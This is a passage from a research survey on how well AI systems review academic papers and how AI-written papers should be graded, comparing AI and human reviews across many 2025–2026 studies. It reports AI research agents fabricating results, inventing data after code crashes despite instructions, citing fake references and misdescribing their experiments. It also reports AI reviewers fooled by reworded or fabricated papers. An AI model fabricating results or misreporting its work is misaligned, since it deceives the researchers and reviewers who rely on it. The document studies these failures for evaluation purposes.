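and the highest correlation that a perfect grader can expect with that average is the square root of this number. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated r at 0.327 for ICLR 2025, where papers had about four reviewers each. The average of four reviews then has a reliability of 0.663, and the ceiling is about 0.81. With a single reviewer the ceiling is much lower. If two reviewers correlate at 0.41, as in Jiang and Ng's test, a perfect grader would reach about √0.41 = 0.64 with either of them. Their system's 0.42 equals human agreement but still leaves room for improvement.

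Acceptance decisions are fragile partly because many papers are rated close to the cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modeled ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. Under this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating of each paper by a single level would have flipped the decision for about 30% of submissions.

Reviewers can agree because they share a bias, but the formula treats all agreement between them as truth and disagreement as noise. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that acceptance rates at ICLR between 2021 and 2026 ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% depending on the topic, and that papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance in different areas. Some topics may attract better work. But if reviewers or area chairs favor certain topics, a grader that learns to favor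 them too will match the decisions more closely without getting better at judging research.

Some of the human reviews may also be partly AI-written. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. When an AI grader's scores match those reviews, they are partly matching the output of another AI model.

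### When the model already knows the paper

An AI reviewer may also match a human decision because its training data included the paper, or even the decision, a problem called contamination. Yamada and colleagues compared the reviewer's balanced accuracy on papers from before and after the end of the model's training data. It was 69% on the earlier papers and 66% on the later ones. The drop could reflect slight contamination or none, because the margins of error overlap and the two sets of papers differ in other ways.

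Georgantas used a model whose training data ended in August 2025, five months before ICLR released its decisions. The training data could still have included early versions of the papers from arXiv, but leaving out the 70 papers posted there before the cutoff only changed the AUC from 0.82 to 0.83. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, tested directly whether the model could identify published papers. From the titles and author names of finance papers, the model labeled 90% as having unknown publication status. Most of the papers it labeled as published were still unpublished. Its scores predicted the real outcomes even after the researchers adjusted for these "published" labels.

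Newer models have memorized more papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) gave several models only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of them and named the first author of 27, all correctly. It recognized none of 20 invented titles. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, recognized none of the 60 papers, so contamination has to be checked separately for each model.

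The older Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have given higher scores to papers it claimed to recognize, whether or not the claim was true. In its reviews of decided papers, it claimed to recognize 11 and accepted all of them, although ICLR had rejected three and a fourth had been withdrawn. Guo expected about five acceptances, based on how the model treated similar papers. The model also claimed to recognize 19 submissions to ICLR 2027 that first appeared on arXiv months after its own release. Opus 5.5 claimed recognition in 14 reviews and accepted five of those papers, exactly as many as expected.

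The cleanest solution is to grade papers before anyone knows the outcome. Guo has done this for up to 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2027 and published time-stamped analysis plans. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on December 16, 2026.

### From too lenient to too harsh

AI reviewers have long had a reputation for scoring generously. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026, using the versions that the human reviewers saw. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3 out of 10, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and the open models Llama 4 and Qwen3 each gave 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers fairly well, and its scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the average human scores. The other two models' correlations were close to zero, and they gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same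 scores.

Huang and Zhou measured how such generosity affects decisions. They had GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, rate 232 ICLR 2025 papers from their abstracts. It gave 97% of them a score between 6 and 8, and 6 was the threshold for acceptance. It rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below the threshold. Huang and Zhou then moved the threshold for all 11,513 scored submissions so that the model rejected the right share of them. Its agreement with the human verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112. A single human reviewer reached 0.341. The adjustment removed the leniency, but most of the remaining gap came from the model ranking the papers badly.

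Instructions in the prompt can also bring AI scores closer to human scores without much improving the match in how they rank papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tested a prompt that gave the model the average rating at large conferences, about 5.0 to 5.5, and instructed it to choose the lower of two scores when undecided. Guo reports that this kind of guidance cut the average gap between AI and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.377 to 0.387.

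The newest models are instead harsher than human reviewers. Guo had 20 models, all released in 2026, score ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). On 183 random submissions, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gave 62% of the papers a 3 or a 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, gave those scores to only 10% of the same papers. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24% of all their initial reviews that year, so both companies' models went from too lenient to too harsh within months.

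Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not close the gap. In a smaller test with this prompt, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

To find out why scores fell between the two versions, Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews of 79 papers and had both versions rate the critiques alone. The share of these papers with a 3 or a 4 had fallen by 51 percentage points. The newer model's harsher critiques accounted for 35 points of the drop, and another 30 came from the older model giving papers better scores than its own critiques seemed to justify. The newer model was more generous when rating the same critique, which offset 14 points.

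AI reviewers still give a narrow range of scores. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, while human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 about one time in six. Even among award-winning papers, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 it did not recognize.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

AI reviewers' rankings of papers probably do match human decisions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by counting critical comments instead of comparing scores, on the theory that weaker papers should receive more of them. It paired strong and weak papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, judging strength by citations, decisions, reviewers' scores or a mix of these. The weaker paper received more critical comments in 83% of pairs when GPT-5.5 wrote them, 74% with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 60% with three of the four cheaper models. However, the pairs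 came from opposite ends of the scale, which probably made the weaker paper easier to identify. The papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have known which ones became famous.

Guo's test avoids both problems. Each model rated a paper and also estimated the percentage of submissions it would beat. Guo compared these percentiles with the average score from two human reviewers, then compared a third human reviewer's scores with the same average. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.44, and the third human reached 0.23. On 119 papers, the two OpenAI models reached 0.31 and 0.32, and the third human reached 0.14. The intervals for the models' leads over the third human just include zero, so the safer conclusion is that the models were at least about as good as one more reviewer. The human reviewers agreed so little that, by the ceiling formula, even a perfect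 grader would reach only about 0.55 on the papers that Opus 5.5 graded.

The percentiles separated accepted papers from rejected ones better than the ratings did. On papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings did no better than chance (AUC 0.49) because it gave nearly every paper a 2, but its percentiles reached 0.66. Gemini 4 Argon's AUC was 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. Percentiles were also more consistent between model versions than accept decisions were. The percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers, even though the two versions disagreed about whether to accept 25 of them. A tester who wants to know whether an agent's papers are improving should therefore use the same reviewer version throughout.

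Nearly all of this evidence comes from human-written papers, and an AI reviewer that ranks those well may still misjudge AI-written ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025) matched AI-written papers with human-written ones and found that three AI reviewers all scored the AI-written papers higher. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps makes disagreement more likely, so the result doesn't show how often AI reviewers get such comparisons wrong.

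Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models from different years. One of their main findings was that scores rose steadily with the models' release dates. Better research would produce that trend, but so would writing that appeals more and more to an AI reviewer, so the trend alone doesn't show that the research improved.

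## Are AI-written reviews as good as expert reviews?

A reviewer's report usually contains comments for the authors and a verdict for the editor, and either can be good when the other is bad. Suppose a reviewer of a study on free school lunches notices that the schools offering them were richer to begin with. The reviewer explains how to correct for this but recommends publishing the paper as it stands. The authors learn how to fix their study, but an editor who follows the verdict will publish it uncorrected. Another reviewer who writes only "not convincing, reject" gives the editor the right verdict without helping the authors fix the problem.

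Comparing AI scores with acceptance decisions tests only the verdict, and a model can be good at scoring papers but bad at commenting on them, or the reverse. Klotzbücher and colleagues reported, for example, that GPT-5 Pro found many of the same problems as The Unjournal's experts but rated the papers more generously. In 2026, several teams compared the comments themselves. AI reviews did well in most of these comparisons, but in one study the papers' authors usually preferred their human referee.

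### Claude against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a service their institute at Harvard runs for academics who want comments on a draft before submitting it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages of constructive advice. The service tells reviewers not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal, so the study doesn't test how well they make that judgment.

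The sample included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality, and former journal editors called the reviews some of the best they had seen.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged the reviews. It first identified which of seven areas applied to the manuscript: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then picked the better review overall and in each area, and rated both reviews from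 0 to 10. It made each comparison in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times.

The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the human review won none, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, the judge's choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that Claude won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% on each of the other three areas. Its reviews had an average rating of 8.7, compared with 6.0 for the experts'.

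The experts did worst on figures and tables, where they averaged 2.95 and Claude averaged 7.57. Many of their reviews did not mention the figures. On sources, the experts averaged 4.73 and Claude averaged 9.55, but much of that lead came from web search. Without it, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. Scoring by area favors a reviewer who covers everything over one who spends two pages on the most important problem. That can't fully explain Claude's lead, because Claude also won every comparison on methods and weaknesses.

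King and Worthington also tested whether length or writing style explained Claude's wins. Claude won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were about the same length. When Claude rewrote the human reviews in an AI style without changing their points, the human reviews still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later check in which the judge also had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

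There is much less evidence from human judges. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten random pairs of reviews without knowing that AI had written some of them, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. They had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review seemed more helpful but not whether its criticisms were right. The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%), a result 新智元 emphasizes. But GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so the 87% probably just reflects how often the editors chose it too.

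### Who made more mistakes?

To check accuracy, King and Worthington split the reviews into separate claims and had a model compare each one with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks when section 5 reported them. The model marked 152 of 956 human claims as wrong (15.9%) and 57 of Claude's 1,039 (5.5%). It found at least one error in 64% of the human reviews and 37% of Claude's.

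The model doing the checking seems to have been reliable. People rechecked 90 of its decisions and agreed with 87, and in the other three it had wrongly marked Claude down. It also caught all 258 false statements that the team planted. None of Claude's 651 references with a standard identifier was invented.

These error rates come from the matched reviews, not the tuned reviews that produced the headline win rates. They also measure how carefully a reviewer read the paper, which is only part of whether a review is correct. For example, if a reviewer recommends a statistical method that nobody in the field would use, the check won't count it as an error because nothing in the manuscript contradicts the advice.

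Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, raises other objections: an AI model generated the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews, very few of the papers were qualitative, and the former editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. He still believes AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result as it applies to helping authors but points out that it doesn't cover peer review's other job, deciding what to publish. King and Worthington agree that they did not test this.

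### Scientists judge the criticisms one by one

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers in the scientists' own subfields. All the papers had appeared in *Nature* or related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, which had published the original referees' reports. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They read the version of each paper posted before review and could open its figures, supplementary files and code where available.

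The team split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and the scientists spent 469 hours rating them. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was also at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A "fully positive" criticism is correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

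| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human but raised more significant points when they were right. Only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human on fully positive criticisms. The scientists also judged each review as a whole, and thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human in 49% of cases and the other two models each did so in just under a third.

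The rules of the comparison affect these percentages. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, while human reviews had no limit and averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but the limit also made the AI reviewers leave out minor comments that would have lowered their percentages. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have received about twice as many first-rate criticisms from the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers were also told to support each point with quotations, which must have helped their ratings for evidence.

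The AI models' lead on significance also depends on the least reliable of the three ratings. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on correctness and 88% on evidence, but only 60% on significance.

The two studies seem to disagree about accuracy. Claude made far fewer errors than the experts in King and Worthington's check, but all three models in Kim and colleagues' study made more than the best human reviewer. Part of the reason may be that Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested. The studies also used different standards for judging errors. A scientist can reject a criticism because it misunderstands how a subfield works, even when nothing in the manuscript contradicts it. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect points came from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long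 papers and supplementary files, and making too much of minor issues.

### What a panel of AI reviewers would miss

Editors use several reviewers partly because each notices different things. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same only if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says a graph lacks error bars and another says its colors are hard to read, those count as different criticisms even though both are about the same graph.

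By this definition, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as the 26% that another human raised. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in some new and mostly correct criticism.

Replacing the whole panel of human reviewers with AI is riskier, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often and miss many of the criticisms humans make. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

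Kim and colleagues also turned the ratings into PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that grades AI reviews automatically. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5% and GPT-5.4 41.4%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a reviewer's points that are good) and recall (the share of the known good points that it finds). A reviewer with 95% precision would score 50% if it found about a third of the known good points, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's criticisms are wrong. A single human expert would probably score low as well, because each expert raises few of the points that another reviewer raises.

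The balance between precision and recall depends heavily on how many points a reviewer makes. *CMU Paper Reviewer*, the project page for the team's own reviewing tool, reports a precision of 95.5% with an average of 4.7 points per paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer reached 59.8% with 11.1 points. When the team let its tool make up to 15 points, its best setup had an F1 score of 58.6%, the highest reported. Scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, far below the 95.5%, so precision on the benchmark does not predict what experts would think, and the benchmark is safer to use for comparing AI reviewers with one another.

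### When authors and AI judges disagree

In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked researchers to rank three AI reports on a paper they had written by how useful each report was for improving it. The papers were 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, systems in which several AI agents debate the paper. Havranek and Irsova had built both systems and expected them to beat the single pass. They registered their plan in advance, hid which system had written each report, and gave all the reports the same template and a common length.

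The authors preferred the single pass. Its average rank was 0.66 places better than mad-research's (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places better than paper-workshop's (0.16 to 0.95), although paper-workshop processed about thirty times as much text.

Some authors also remembered the referee report from the journal that had handled their paper. They usually ranked it above all three AI reports and never ranked it last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the referee report last.

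The authors' ranking doesn't prove that the referees were better. The authors knew which report was the referee's, were relying on memory, and may have felt grateful to someone who had helped them get published. The referees had also presumably seen earlier drafts with more to fix, while the AI reviewed finished papers. An AI judge, however, might mark down a referee for raising problems that the authors had since corrected.

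The authors ranked the three AI reports without knowing which system had written which, so their ranking avoids these problems. Here too an AI judge disagreed with the authors, who preferred the single pass, while Gemini would have put paper-workshop first. The disagreement can't be explained by loyalty to human referees, since AI wrote all three reports, or by a model favoring its own writing, since no Gemini model wrote any of them.

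This matters for any evaluation that relies on an AI judge. AI reviewers often make the same criticisms, so an AI judge may well give extra credit for points it would have made itself. Choosing a judge from a different company, as King and Worthington and Project APE did, doesn't remove preferences that models share. Rewriting a human review in an AI style can't correct for this either, because the review still makes the same points.

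King and Worthington also had editors judge a sample of the same pairs, and the editors' choices make their result stronger than one from AI judges alone. But the editors had not read the papers. A blind comparison of the human and Claude reviews by the researchers who wrote the 124 manuscripts would have been a much better test, because they knew where their papers were weak and many had already rated their human review.

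### A conference pilot and two journals

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the conference had 28,000 program committee members and received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. The organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at finding technical errors.

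The reviews were labeled, so the test was not blind, and people who like or dislike AI may have rated them accordingly. AI reviewers also ought to be good at finding technical errors. An interview in Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* describes AI as strongest on things anyone can check, such as a number in the text that doesn't match the table, and weaker at judging whether research is new or important.

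Two smaller comparisons at medical journals reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviews raised more detailed and more varied points. They concluded that AI could screen papers for basic errors but lacked insight and critical judgment. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared human reviews of 40 manuscripts with reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

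| Comparison | AI reviewer | Who or what judged | What counted as good | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | The better review, overall and by area | AI |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45 scientists in the field | Correct, significant and well-supported points | Best human on correctness, AI on significance |
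| Havranek and Irsova | One model alone and two debate systems | Authors of the papers | Usefulness for improving the paper | Human |
| Havranek and Irsova | The same | Three AI judges | A ranking of the same kinds of report | AI |
| AAAI-26 | One AI review per paper | Authors and committee members | Finding technical errors | AI |
| *BMJ Open* | ChatGPT | A comparison of the reports' content | Detailed and varied points | Human |
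| Cardiology journal | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Two editors | Seven quality criteria | AI on five of seven |

The two journals' results may conflict because the studies measured different things. A short, well-organized review that makes three good points could please an editor but still score low on the number of different points it raises. Longer reviews can also score higher on this measure because they have room for more points. Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns in human reviews than a single human reviewer did, but most of this advantage disappeared once they accounted for the length of the reviews.

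The choice of model and prompt matters too. *BMJ Open*'s reviewers were compared only with ChatGPT, while the cardiology editors also read reviews by Claude and Gemini. The same model reviews very differently when given a brief request than when given a long prompt, a search engine and the paper's code. In King and Worthington's figures, Claude's win rate on sources rose from 62% in the matched condition to 100% in the tuned condition.

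The most direct measure of a review's usefulness is whether it leads to a better paper, but King and Worthington did not track what authors did with the comments. Researchers could test this by randomly giving each author an AI or a human review, then having experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind each author had received.

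## What do graders miss when they see only the manuscript?

Most graders of AI-written papers see only the manuscript, and an agent can write a convincing manuscript about an experiment that failed or never ran. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded 117 AI-written papers with and without the artifacts. Judged on the manuscripts alone, the best agent's papers looked about as good as an average ICLR submission, but in nearly a third of them the text did not match the agent's own code or results.

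### ResearchArena

Zhang and colleagues released this test, called ResearchArena, in May 2026. They gave three general-purpose agents short guidelines and left the research to them. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running the company's own K2.5 model. Each agent received a broad area of computer science, such as computer vision or operating systems, and had to find an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and revise its own work. Each agent did this three times in each of 13 areas, producing 39 papers. The whole project cost about $1,000, or $9 per paper. The team graded all 117 papers, so the scores don't reflect only the best ones.

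The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which searches the literature but does not examine code, scored the manuscripts. For comparison, it scored 200 submissions to ICLR 2025 and 102 papers by FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma.

The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files. They were told to compare every number in the paper's tables with the saved results, check that the code did what the paper described, and look up the references. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper and its artifacts by hand. They concentrated on integrity because they could check reported numbers against the saved results, whereas novelty is more a matter of opinion. They had read the AI reviews, so their findings aren't fully independent of them.

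### The scores from the manuscripts

The table gives the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's average scores out of 10. The reviewer doesn't give a verdict, so the team read each review and decided whether it amounted to a recommendation to accept.

| Papers | Number | Average score | Recommended for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
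| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate, the human papers averaged 5.42, so Claude Code's papers scored about the same. But these scores differ little between good and bad papers. ICLR's human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored the same accepted papers only 0.25 points higher. If its scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 75% in Jiang and Ng's own test. The written reviews were also less favorable to Claude Code's papers than the scores were. They favored accepting a smaller share of its papers than of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

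FARS scored lower than Claude Code, although each FARS paper cost about $1,040. *FARS* (2026) reports that 55 human reviewers wrote 282 reviews, covering 140 of the system's 166 papers. Sixteen papers had an average score of 6, the highest in the study. They included 14 of the 45 papers with only one review but just 2 of the 95 with more, so one generous reviewer could easily make a paper look better than it was. An integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of the 140 papers.

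### What the code and logs revealed

Scores fell for all three agents when the graders could see the artifacts. The percentages in this table come from the inspection by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Text doesn't match code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
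| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues group these problems into three failure modes. "Fabricated results" covers the first two kinds as well as lesser faults, such as a setting that differs between the text and the code. "Underpowered" experiments are too narrow to support a conclusion, for example because the agent used one small dataset. In a "plan/execution mismatch", the agent dropped or changed something it had planned, such as a comparison with an existing method.

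Graders can find some of these problems without artifacts. A careful reader of the manuscript can see that an experiment used only one dataset, and anyone can look up a reference. Invented numbers are much harder to spot. In one Kimi Code paper about adapting vision models to new images, the code generated the paper's results by randomly varying prewritten scores. Another Kimi Code paper, on privacy, scored 5.30 from its manuscript, almost the same as the average rejected ICLR paper, but all three reviewers who saw its artifacts gave it 0.

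Codex planned about six experiments per project and often described its papers as pilot studies, so it had fewer results to report or invent. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments and finished in 4.1 hours on average, while Claude Code planned about 11 and took 13 hours. More computing power didn't help Codex. When the team repeated Codex's work in eight areas with eight faster processors instead of one, its average score with artifacts fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26.

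The drop in scores can't all be due to the artifacts, because the graders and the scale changed too. The agents could give only even-numbered scores, and they were told to reject any paper with fake references or mismatched results. Their acceptance threshold of 8 was strict, since human reviewers gave the accepted ICLR papers in the sample an average of 6.54. The team concludes that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top conference. A lower threshold would hardly change this, since only one paper averaged 6 or higher.

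The order of the top two agents is less certain. On average, Claude Code gave its own papers 4.6 and Codex's 4.0, while Codex gave its own 3.9 and Claude Code's 2.9. Kimi Code gave much higher scores than either and rated Claude Code's papers above Codex's. Without Kimi Code's reviews, Codex would have come first.

### Invented results, from 2025 to now

A year earlier, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had found that agents were inventing results. The benchmark has 201 open-ended tasks taken from machine-learning workshops. Two AI models act as the judge, and they can see the code as well as the paper. To check the judge, ten experienced reviewers graded papers, two to a paper. The judge's scores differed from a reviewer's about as much as two reviewers' scores differed from each other, although a comparison this small could miss a moderate difference.

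The benchmark's best-known finding is that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of cases. That figure represents 8 of 10 tasks, all carried out by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to more than 90%.

The logs showed that when its code crashed, the agent often made up data to finish the paper, even when its instructions forbade this. Human reviewers caught some cases from the manuscript because the numbers were implausible. In one paper, a random method scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The AI judge found more cases because it could read the code and logs.

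Newer agents still do this, but the rates vary widely with the agent and the test. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), seven models had integrity problems in 34.2% of 231 runs. Each scenario was a dilemma between honesty and finishing the task, so the rate in ordinary research may be lower. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit of AI-written papers that found 21.2% of their claims were fabricated. AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabricated claims.

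The word "fabricated" can be misleading, however. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines 135 submissions to the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), only 21 of which passed its integrity check. Numbers with no source accounted for a minority of the failures. In many, the agent had attached a real number to the wrong claim, for example by reporting the accuracy from a trial run as the final result. That number would appear in the logs, so a check has to establish where each number came from as well as whether it exists.

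### Testing reviewers with unsound papers

The missing artifacts matter more because AI reviewers can't reliably recognize bad research from the manuscript. Science News covered their weaknesses in July 2026 in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). The article draws in part on *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which had AI models reword 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions without running new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a 1-to-10 scale. The rewording cost about 25 cents per paper.

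The changes were mostly stylistic, and many of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the results did not support. Clearer papers arguably deserve higher scores, but the gain is large compared with the 0.25-point gap between the scores the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a different reviewer, gave to accepted and rejected papers.

Those 60 papers described real research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and asked three OpenAI models to review them. They used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one roughly matched the conference's acceptance rate, and the looser one was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance. The reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fake papers at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one, depending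 on how the papers presented their claims. The team didn't send any of the papers to a conference, so these rates don't show how often human reviewers would be fooled.

At least one of the three AI reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, but reviewers who raised concerns often still gave a score high enough for acceptance. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to check specifically for fabrication, the share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. On a mix of real and fake papers, the most accurate reviewer classified 67% correctly and wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones.

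These models are old now, and Guo found that the newest reviewers are much harsher. They would presumably accept fewer fake papers, but also fewer real ones.

Other researchers have altered real papers to see which faults AI reviewers notice. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test with nearly 150 papers in which the reviewers failed to detect faulty reasoning. Newer systems do better on specific errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

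A system could also catch many errors by flagging everything, and Litvak did not count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the faults flagged in unaltered papers were clearly false alarms, though the share reached 22.7% for one system on machine-learning papers.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. This is a serious weakness for judging AI-written papers, because p-hacking also works by leaving information out.

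### Why a good manuscript proves so little

Detailed, fluent writing used to be a fairly good sign of careful work, because a researcher who could describe an experiment step by step had usually done it. An agent can write the same description without running anything. In *MLR-Bench*, where the judge could see the code, complete papers from three models averaged 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness.

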